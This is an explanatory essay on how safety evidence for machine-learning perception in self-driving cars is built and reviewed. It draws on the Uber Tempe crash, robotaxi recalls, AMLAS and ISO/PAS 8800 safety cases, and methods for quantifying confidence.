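The constants k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm. If k were 0.02 and b were 0.3 metres, for example, the algorithm would be certain to find an obstacle 0.7 metres high from 20 metres away. With a one-second delay and braking at 5 m/s², a car travelling at 36 km/h needs 20 metres to stop, so 36 km/h would be its highest provably safe speed for obstacles of that height.

In Perception Simplex, the safety layer stops the car whenever the network has missed a dangerous obstacle. This is safe but often more cautious than necessary. The new design first sends the violated constraint to the learned part to get another plan. If the safety layer can verify the new plan, the car follows it; otherwise, the car stops.

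Bansal and colleagues prove that the chosen action is always safe under three assumptions:

- The safety layer never approves an unsafe action.
- The car starts in a state from which a safe action exists, and each safe action leads to another such state.
- The safety layer is operating within its own validity conditions.

The last assumption also needs a run-time check, because dense fog or smoke can scatter laser light and put the lidar outside its validity conditions at the same time as the camera.

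The design also lets the safety layer use the network's lane detection, although safety standards normally forbid a safety layer from using unverified outputs. Bansal and colleagues allow this when the function producing the output is independent of obstacle detection, meaning that neither function passes its output to the other, directly or through other components. But two networks that share a camera can still fail together in glare, so engineers would have to measure how often both are wrong at the same time.

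The guarantee covers whether an obstacle exists, but not what it is. A lidar channel could keep the car from hitting a stop sign, but it could not make the car obey the sign. The closest equivalent for obeying signs is a map of their positions.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

Uber's car had a simpler second channel, Volvo's built-in emergency braking, but it shut down whenever Uber's software was driving. Both systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between competing commands. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, which assumed ideal sensors, its system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her path and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

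The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crossing. NTSB reconstructed what Uber's software made of her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or other, alternating | Standing still or driving in the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Standing still, then riding in the next lane |
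| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough for the car to stop. Uber had limited the software's braking to 7 m/s², with the deceleration building up over 1.4 seconds. Within those limits the car needed about 42 metres to stop, so it would have avoided the crash if it had started braking a little more than two seconds before impact.

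The software would therefore have met a guarantee to detect every obstacle, but not a guarantee to classify each one correctly. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and each time it changed her class it erased the record of her movement and had to predict her path from scratch. The NTSB links this to an assumption in the design, which did not consider pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's cars had already driven this 11.2-mile loop about 50,000 times, so even extensive driving on a route does not remove the need to list who may be on it.

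Other parts of the system failed as well. When the software recognized the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, because Uber was worried about false alarms. It was also designed not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent the collision. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing cause. The timeline can't show whether the training data contained too few people pushing bicycles.

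### What recalls reveal

Recalls cover more kinds of failure, but the notices rarely identify the component at fault. NHTSA (2025) lists 1,212 Waymo systems whose software could let the car hit chains and gates. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists the cause as "NR", or not reported. The cause field is empty in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), about a robotaxi that met an impassable flooded road, and in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), about freeway construction zones.

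Before the construction-zone recall, Waymo robotaxis had driven past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Campbell (2026) reports a similar problem at Zoox in *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*.

| Recall | What probably failed | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
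| Chains and gates | A guarantee to detect or avoid thin barriers | Whether the car missed the barrier or misjudged it |
| Flooded road | The assumption that an open road is passable | Whether the car detected the water |
| Construction zones | The assumption that the ramp is open | Whether the car detected the closure signs |
| Smoke | The assumption of clear air | Whether smoke hid objects or looked like one |

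If the network missed the closure signs, it needs better data or training, but retraining won't help if the network reported the signs and the planner didn't act on them. An operator can respond faster than either fix allows by narrowing the assumptions, for example by keeping cars off roads that may flood. Waymo made operational changes on the day of the flood incident.

Closed roads remained a problem. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026, after some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. A stop-sign contract rarely covers police officers, although an officer can overrule the sign.

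Field data can also cast doubt on a fix. Waymo robotaxis had passed stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin that had extended their stop arms, which carry a small stop sign. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said its corrected software was fully deployed, so the fix did not end the problem. But the later period was almost a year long, so engineers would need the number of incidents per bus encountered to know whether the fix helped. It is also unclear whether the network missed the stop arms or the planner misapplied the rule.

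### Drift and the failures that leave no trace

Some assumptions concern how often things occur, such as thick fog in 1% of driving. These can be confirmed from a fleet's records but not from a single frame. If fog rises to 3%, or a highway authority introduces a new sign, the operating profile has drifted and the weighted miss rate needs recalculating.

With a map of stop signs, a fleet operator can monitor the detector's miss rate directly, without labelling images. Suppose the fleet passes 10,000 mapped stop signs a week and the detector usually misses 200. If misses were independent, the weekly count would rarely differ from 200 by more than about 28 by chance, so a week with 260 misses deserves investigation. The normal variation is larger than this because the detector tends to miss the same signs repeatedly. The count also excludes newly installed signs until somebody maps them.

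Novelty detectors are also more useful for reviewing stored frames than in the moving car. A false alarm in the car can make it brake unnecessarily, while one on a stored frame only takes a reviewer a few seconds to check.

Most field data, though, comes from events that someone noticed. If a car detects a stop sign that isn't there, it brakes and leaves a record, but missing a real sign at an empty junction usually leaves none. Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 errors of each kind, and one missed sign in 50 leads to hard braking or a crash. The log then contains 1,000 false detections and 20 misses. Engineers who rely on it may raise the confidence threshold, which reduces false detections but causes more misses, most of them unrecorded. NHTSA asks Tesla for every change made to reduce false braking in poor visibility and its effect on missed detections.

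Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from consistently identifying all relevant crashes, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. The public has even less information, because the federal crash records described in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) contain redactions.

Operators can correct the bias by also storing randomly chosen stretches of uneventful driving and having people label the signs in them. The binomial calculation then gives an upper limit on the miss rate for the fleet's current roads and weather.

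## What a safety reviewer should ask for

The safety case has to connect the label audit, the miss rate and the proof about haze, because each supports a different part of the contract and none shows that the car is safe. The case starts from a main claim, such as "the detector meets its contract wherever the car is allowed to drive", splits it into smaller claims and backs each one with evidence. Engineers often draw this as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols for claims, assumptions and evidence.

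### Six points that need support

In their 2019 safety-case pattern, Burton and colleagues mark six points in the argument tree where a reader could accept the evidence and still doubt the conclusion. Developers have to add a separate argument at each point.

| Point | Question for the stop-sign detector |
|---|---|
| Assumptions | Is the fog on the route ever thicker than the contract allows? |
| Thresholds | If the detector finds signs in 95% of frames, does the car stop in time? |
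| Training process | Why did the developers choose this network and these settings? |
| Training data | Do the images contain enough half-hidden signs in fog? |
| Test data | Would these test images expose a dangerous weakness? |
| Performance evidence | Does a good test score mean few missed signs on the road? |

The first two points belong to the part of the safety case about the whole vehicle, so the detector's developers can't settle them alone.

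Burton and colleagues also write out what the last point requires. Let E be a score measured on a sample s, such as the mAP on the test images. The score is useful to the safety case only if this implication holds:

E(s) > target score ⇒ probability of G(i, M(i)), given A(i) > required contract performance

Developers usually report a metric score and leave the reader to assume that it implies the safety requirement is met. That implication fails for the stop-sign detector, since a detector can reach an mAP of 0.90 and still miss 10% of signs. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) note that it is often unclear how a metric relates to a safety requirement, or how to choose its target value.

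### Four categories of evidence

A framework from 2022 groups the evidence by what it can contribute:

1. Direct estimates of the failure rate, such as the share of stop signs missed in a test.
2. Tests for particular weaknesses, such as sensitivity to haze or unreliable confidence scores.
3. Evidence that measures taken during development worked, such as collecting more images of heavy rain.
4. Evidence that measures taken while driving work, such as an alarm for unfamiliar scenes.

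The first category addresses the guarantee most directly, but few tests are large enough to establish a very low miss rate. The other categories have to provide credible grounds for extending the result to signs outside the test. The third is the easiest to overrate, because developers can often show that they took a precaution without showing that it reduced misses. A reviewer should ask for the miss rate in heavy rain when the model is trained with and without the added images.

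Two pieces of evidence strengthen each other only if they could fail for different reasons. If a haze test and a miss rate both use the same faulty labels, those labels could make both results wrong, even if the methods look different.

### The documents AMLAS produces

AMLAS, the method behind the stop-sign example, links the safety case to the steps of development. Paterson and colleagues describe six stages and the documents each should produce.

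| Stage | Main documents |
|---|---|
| Scope | Descriptions of the system and its surroundings, safety requirements for the component |
| Requirements | Requirements on performance and robustness, results of validating them |
| Data | Data requirements and their justification, three datasets, a log of how the team made them |
| Training | The model, a log of design decisions, internal test results |
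| Verification | Justification of the verification data, results of tests and proofs |
| Deployment | Log of assumptions about hardware and software, integration test plan and results |

Each stage also comes with an argument pattern, a partly completed tree that developers fill in with their own claims and documents. The patterns make missing documents easy to spot, but they can't reveal wrong numbers, which a reviewer can find only by comparing the figures. For example, SMIRK's safety case follows AMLAS but still contains the mismatch between a 1% requirement and a 3% test limit.

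The deployment stage covers the easily forgotten risk that a network may behave differently on the hardware where it will run. In the stop-sign example, the car's computer needs a lighter software library that stores the network's weights less precisely, so Paterson and colleagues repeat the verification on the car's own hardware.

Other teams have used AMLAS for a sepsis treatment adviser and a wildfire alert system. Deployment of a system for diagnosing prostate cancer revealed a hazard that its designers had not listed. The system could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the tissue, so the team had to reopen its hazard analysis. Paterson and colleagues leave several questions open, including how to define precise metrics for safety requirements (the second of the six points) and how to justify the data requirements on safety grounds (the fourth).

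### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires

ISO/PAS 8800 is the road-vehicle standard that the stop-sign example applies. Published in December 2024 as ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), it covers AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It is a Publicly Available Specification, a type of document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Hawkins summarizes its requirements, and these bear most directly on the evidence:

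- Each AI safety requirement traces back to a requirement on the system, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of failure.
- Each dataset requirement traces to an AI safety requirement, and developers analyse how gaps in the data could violate it.
- Every test case has a pass or fail criterion, and testing covers both the separate components and the integrated system.
- Verification provides evidence that the system meets its requirements and confidence that it has no unintended functions.
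- Developers report every requirement that the system doesn't fully meet, or meets for only part of its inputs.
- They assess how differences between the development computer and the car's computer could affect safety.

Hawkins's list omits independent verification data, but in his example people outside the development team create the verification set, and AMLAS calls this independence crucial. A reviewer should therefore ask for independent data explicitly instead of assuming that a claim of conformity includes it.

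ISO/PAS 8800 also leaves the thresholds to the developers, so two detectors with very different miss rates could both come with a complete set of the standard's documents. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) notes that the standard specifies what developers must achieve but not how to verify or quantify it. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) compares it with other standards and rates its guidance on machine learning as the most comprehensive, but finds that even all of them together don't fully cover the limitations of neural networks.

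### What authorities ask for

Aviation has the most detailed official guidance on this kind of evidence. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA asks applicants to define the operational design domain, derive data requirements from it and keep the test data independent of the training data. In November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been preparing a joint process standard for machine learning in aircraft, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324.

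For automated driving, the United Nations approach combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case, physical tests and reports from vehicles in service. Evidence about the detector would go in the safety case, but the approach sets no miss rate for stop signs.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the data for a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Article 15 requires the system to have appropriate accuracy and robustness, and requires the provider to declare the accuracy figures in the instructions for use.

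Neither article applies directly to a stop-sign detector in a type-approved car. The Act leaves cars and aircraft to their own approval laws, but the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. For systems the articles cover, the Act as adopted in 2024 set start dates of 2 August 2026 for listed uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so anyone relying on a date should check the current consolidated text.

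### A review table for the stop-sign detector

The standards and laws leave the reviewer to decide which findings are serious enough to refuse approval. The table below lists the findings that should justify refusal for each main claim. The checks use raw data wherever possible, so the reviewer can repeat them without relying on the developers' summaries.

| Claim | Document to request | Check to repeat | Ground for refusal |
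|---|---|---|---|
| The permitted miss rate is low enough | Calculation from misses per 1,000 miles to a rate per sign and per frame | Recalculate it with the car's top speed and its worst braking | Nobody can derive the 95%, or the car may drive faster than the calculation assumes |
| The car can tell when the assumptions fail | List of assumptions, each with its unit and means of checking | Play recordings from outside the limits and count the alarms | "High fog" has no visibility in metres, or the alarm comes too late to slow down |
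| The data covers the assumed conditions | Record of conditions, place and source for every image | Count different signs per condition, with real and synthetic images separate | A condition in the contract has no real test images |
| The test labels are right | Labelling rules and results of a blind audit | Search random frames, without seeing the labels, until 300 signs turn up | Unlabelled signs could push the miss rate over the limit |
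| The test is independent | Places, drives and access log for each dataset | Match the positions of test and training signs | The same signs appear in both, or developers saw the test failures and reused the test |
| The detector finds enough signs | Test plan dated before the test, and output for every frame | Recalculate the miss rate and its upper limit, with each sign as one trial | The upper limit is above the permitted rate, overall or in a condition with its own limit |
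| False alarms are rare | Output for long drives, including stretches without signs | Count alarms that last long enough to trigger the brakes | The car would brake every time it passes the same object |
| Positions are accurate | Predicted positions and surveyed positions | Measure the errors in metres for each band of distance | The developers report only IoU |
| The detector tolerates fog | Results by visibility, for real and simulated fog | Rerun a sample of images in small steps of visibility | The results stop short of the contract's limit or come from another network |
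| A proof covers the stated range | The property, the network file and the verifier's output | Rerun the verifier and count proofs, counterexamples and unknowns | The safety case counts "unknown" as proved |
| The car runs the network that the team tested | Hash of the network file and test results from the car's computer | Run the same 1,000 frames on both computers | The outputs differ and nobody has measured the effect on misses |

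Some of these findings are easier to fix than others. Developers can measure position errors in a few days if they have surveyed signs, but they may need months to record enough signs in thick fog.

A project can still go ahead after a refusal. If the evidence supports the detector only down to a visibility of 350 metres, the reviewer can approve it for visibility of 350 metres or more, provided the car can detect thicker fog and respond safely. Hawkins mentions the same option, renegotiating the requirement so that the system only has to work up to a certain level of fog.

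### Following one requirement down to the images

Traceability means that a reader can follow a hazard down to the data and the tests, and back up again. Reviewers can check it by choosing one detail and looking for it at every level. In the stop-sign example, the distance of 80 metres disappears after the first step:

1. The hazard is that the car enters a junction without stopping.
2. The safety requirement is to detect stop signs within 80 metres in 95% of frames.
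3. The machine learning requirement is an mAP of 0.90 over six features, and distance is not one of them.
4. The data requirement asks for every viable combination of the same six features.
5. The images therefore need no record of distance, and the test may contain hardly any signs beyond 50 metres.

Every link is documented, so a check that each requirement has a parent would pass. To find the fault, someone has to compare the content of the two linked items.

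Comparing versions of a document can also expose errors. Paterson and colleagues use the same example as Hawkins but limit the probability of a false detection to less than 1% per frame, which strongly suggests that Hawkins's 99% is a mistake. Their haze curve has the same 0.5 limit as Hawkins's, and they call it an "illustrative example". If the curve in a safety case turned out to be an illustration, no measurement would support the robustness claim.

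### Unfavourable results

A safety case written by the developers will include the tests that went well. To learn about the tests that went badly, a reviewer can ask for the list of known insufficiencies that ISO/PAS 8800 calls for, along with the inputs that trigger them. An empty list for a camera-based detector suggests that nobody searched thoroughly for insufficiencies.

The reviewer should also request the scores of every candidate model, the tests that the team stopped early, and the conditions it removed from the operational design domain, with dates. Hawkins's developers trained many candidates and chose among them using the internal test data. The chosen model's score on that data is therefore probably a little too high, because the choice favours models that were lucky on those images. Only the verification data can correct this, provided the team used it just once.

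A reviewer can learn more from the documents' dates than from their contents. If the team removed high fog from the conditions the contract covers a week after the detector failed in high fog, the narrower contract may still be sound, but the car now needs a reliable way to detect high fog. If the test plan is newer than the test results, the stated confidence level means little.

### What to repeat after retraining

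Retraining changes the detector's weights and could change every output. Evidence about the old network is then at best a reason for optimism about the new one, but evidence about the hazards, the route and the unchanged data remains valid.

| Change | What the team must repeat |
|---|---|
| New weights from the same data | Miss rates, false alarms, robustness tests, proofs, conformal margins, alarm thresholds |
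| New training images | All of the above, plus coverage counts, label audits and the check for shared places |
| New camera or mounting height | All of the above with images from the new camera |
| New chip or compressed weights | Verification on the car's computer, and any proof about the network |
| Higher speed limit or wider operating domain | The hazard calculation first, then every requirement and test that depends on it |
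| New design of stop sign | Data requirements, coverage, training and testing for that sign |

Repeated tests also use up unseen signs, so a reviewer who expects frequent updates should agree with the developers beforehand on how many signs to reserve and how many attempts to allow.

The new version also has to pass in every condition that has its own limit. The earlier detector missed 2% of signs without fog and 40% in high fog, or 2.7% overall. If retraining lowers the first figure to 1.5% but raises the second to 50%, the overall miss rate falls to 2.4%. A team that looks only at the overall rate would release a detector that is worse in high fog, where it was already weakest.

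Some developers accept such trades. A machine learning engineer told Saeeda and Abraham that a regression mainly needs to be "justified by an improvement somewhere else" that may matter more. That is a reasonable way to choose between two prototypes, but if a contract sets a separate limit for fog, an improvement elsewhere can't make up for exceeding it.

### Putting a number on confidence

Even with every document in hand, the reviewer has to judge how much the remaining doubts matter. One group of researchers wants to calculate this. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, use subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. The three add up to 1. After r successes and s failures, they are:

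b = r ÷ (r + s + 2)

d = s ÷ (r + s + 2)

u = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

If the detector finds 950 of 1,000 test signs, belief is 0.948, disbelief 0.050 and uncertainty 0.002. More test signs reduce the uncertainty.

The method can also use one piece of evidence to decide how far to trust another. Suppose an audit of 300 real signs finds that ten have no label. Belief in the labels is then 290 ÷ 302, or 0.960. A step called trust discounting multiplies the belief and disbelief about the detector by this number and assigns the rest to uncertainty. Belief falls to 0.910 and disbelief to 0.048, while uncertainty rises to 0.042. The detector's recall could be between about 91% and 95%, which is close to the range from the formula for unlabelled signs.

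The audit gives a range for recall. Reducing that range to a single figure requires a base rate, the share of the uncertainty to count as success, which nobody measured. The usual default of 0.5 assumes that the detector found half of the signs the labellers overlooked, and gives a recall of 93.1%. In the earlier example the detector found only a fifth of them, and a base rate of 0.2 gives 91.9%.

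In an example based on Herd and Burton's paper, Fraunhofer's *Machine learning metrics as indicator for AI safety* lowers a measured recall of 98% to a conservative estimate of 96%, then to about 95% to account for the model's calibration. The first correction is ordinary statistics, but the second is harder to justify because unreliable confidence scores don't change how many signs the detector found at a fixed threshold. Somebody has to decide how much doubts about calibration should lower the recall estimate.

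Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, apply subjective logic to whole safety contracts. This makes the choice of inputs even more important, because some claims in a contract, such as "the list of weather conditions is complete", have no successes and failures to count. Some methods convert expert ratings from "very low" to "very high" into probabilities, but the result is only as good as the ratings. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) acknowledges that numerical approaches of this kind depend on reliable input values and are subject to "uncertainty and subjective judgement". It also describes a level of ignorance at which people don't know how the system and its surroundings work, so they can't produce reliable numbers.

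The calculation is still worth doing where counts exist. It makes developers account for the fact that 98% on a small test is weaker evidence than 98% on a large one, and it shows which weakness reduces confidence the most. In the example, auditing and correcting the labels would help far more than testing another thousand signs. A reviewer should ask for the inputs, where they came from, and how the results change when the least certain inputs change. A single overall figure, such as "97% confidence that the system is safe", should not be accepted in their place.

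### Listing and answering doubts

The alternative is to write down every reason the claim might be false and then answer the reasons one by one. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby that makes these doubts, called defeaters, part of the safety case. For the claim "the detector finds 95% of stop signs in moderate fog", a list might begin like this:

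- The test streets also appear in the training data. (Answered: the positions don't overlap.)
- The labellers overlooked distant signs. (Answered: a blind audit found none missing among 300.)
- The simulated fog is too easy. (Answered: misses on real and simulated fog agree.)
- The detector relies on the post and misses signs on walls. (Open.)
- The compressed network behaves differently. (Open.)

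Goodenough and colleagues earlier proposed expressing confidence as the number of eliminated doubts out of the total, here 3/5. Herd and Burton stress that this does not mean 60% confidence. The two open doubts could be harmless, or either one could be enough to invalidate the claim, and splitting one answered doubt into three would raise the fraction without any new evidence.

A list of doubts lets a reviewer disagree with a particular line. But the developers write the list, and they will think first of the doubts they can answer. The reviewer should therefore list their own doubts before reading the developers' list, ideally with help from someone who has tried to make the detector fail. A list also doesn't show how serious an open doubt is, so the reviewer still needs numbers, such as the share of signs on the route that hang on walls.

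The two approaches therefore conflict less than their advocates suggest. A reviewer can use counts to settle individual doubts, and the list to see which doubts no count has addressed. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* likewise recommends combining qualitative arguments with quantitative evidence and refining both after release.

### What happens in practice

All this assumes that companies produce the documents while they develop the system, and interviews suggest that many don't. *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* (Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, 2026) reports twelve interviews with industry professionals and researchers about ISO/PAS 8800, and six more to evaluate the paper's own proposals. Some interviewees knew the standard, but their organizations largely lacked formal procedures for following it. No law requires companies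 to follow the standard, and they expect its requirements to change in later editions.

The interviewees also described shortcuts with ISO 26262, the much older standard for faults in vehicle electronics. One said that everybody claims to comply but "nobody does that". Another called it a fairly common problem that programmers write the software before anyone writes the hazard analysis. An analysis written afterwards tends to justify the thresholds the software already meets, so the reviewer should compare its date with that of the first training run.

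Frequent updates make the problem worse. One participant thought it made no sense to compile a safety case for each of thousands of updates, and added that auditors are usually "reasonable" and accept evidence that the company is doing some work. Repeating every test for every minor change would indeed stop development, but a team could update the network as often as it likes during development and submit only a few versions a year for release. Accepting evidence of effort instead of evidence about the new network would defeat the purpose of the review.

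Saeeda and Abraham found a similar backlog, with software updates outpacing re-certification. They recommend a register of overdue work, listing each requirement, test or calibration that no longer matches the current system. For the stop-sign detector, an entry might read "new camera since March, position errors not remeasured". A reviewer can ask for this register and treat any overdue item that affects a guarantee as a missing test.

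Both studies are small and concentrate on people in or near the Swedish car industry. They show that these problems occur but not how often. Their interviewees included far more developers and researchers than people who approve systems, so the studies give little evidence on whether reviewers catch the faults in a safety case.

Better paperwork would not remove all the doubts either. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) examine the remaining gaps between the assurance of AI-based systems and that of conventional safety-critical ones. They trace these gaps to the causes of uncertainty in assurance arguments and propose extensions to current methods, but say only that combining the extensions in one framework "may go some way" to reducing the gaps. A reviewer who finds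 such a gap in the stop-sign case can still restrict the speeds, routes or weather in which the vehicle may drive until the developers have evidence to support wider use.
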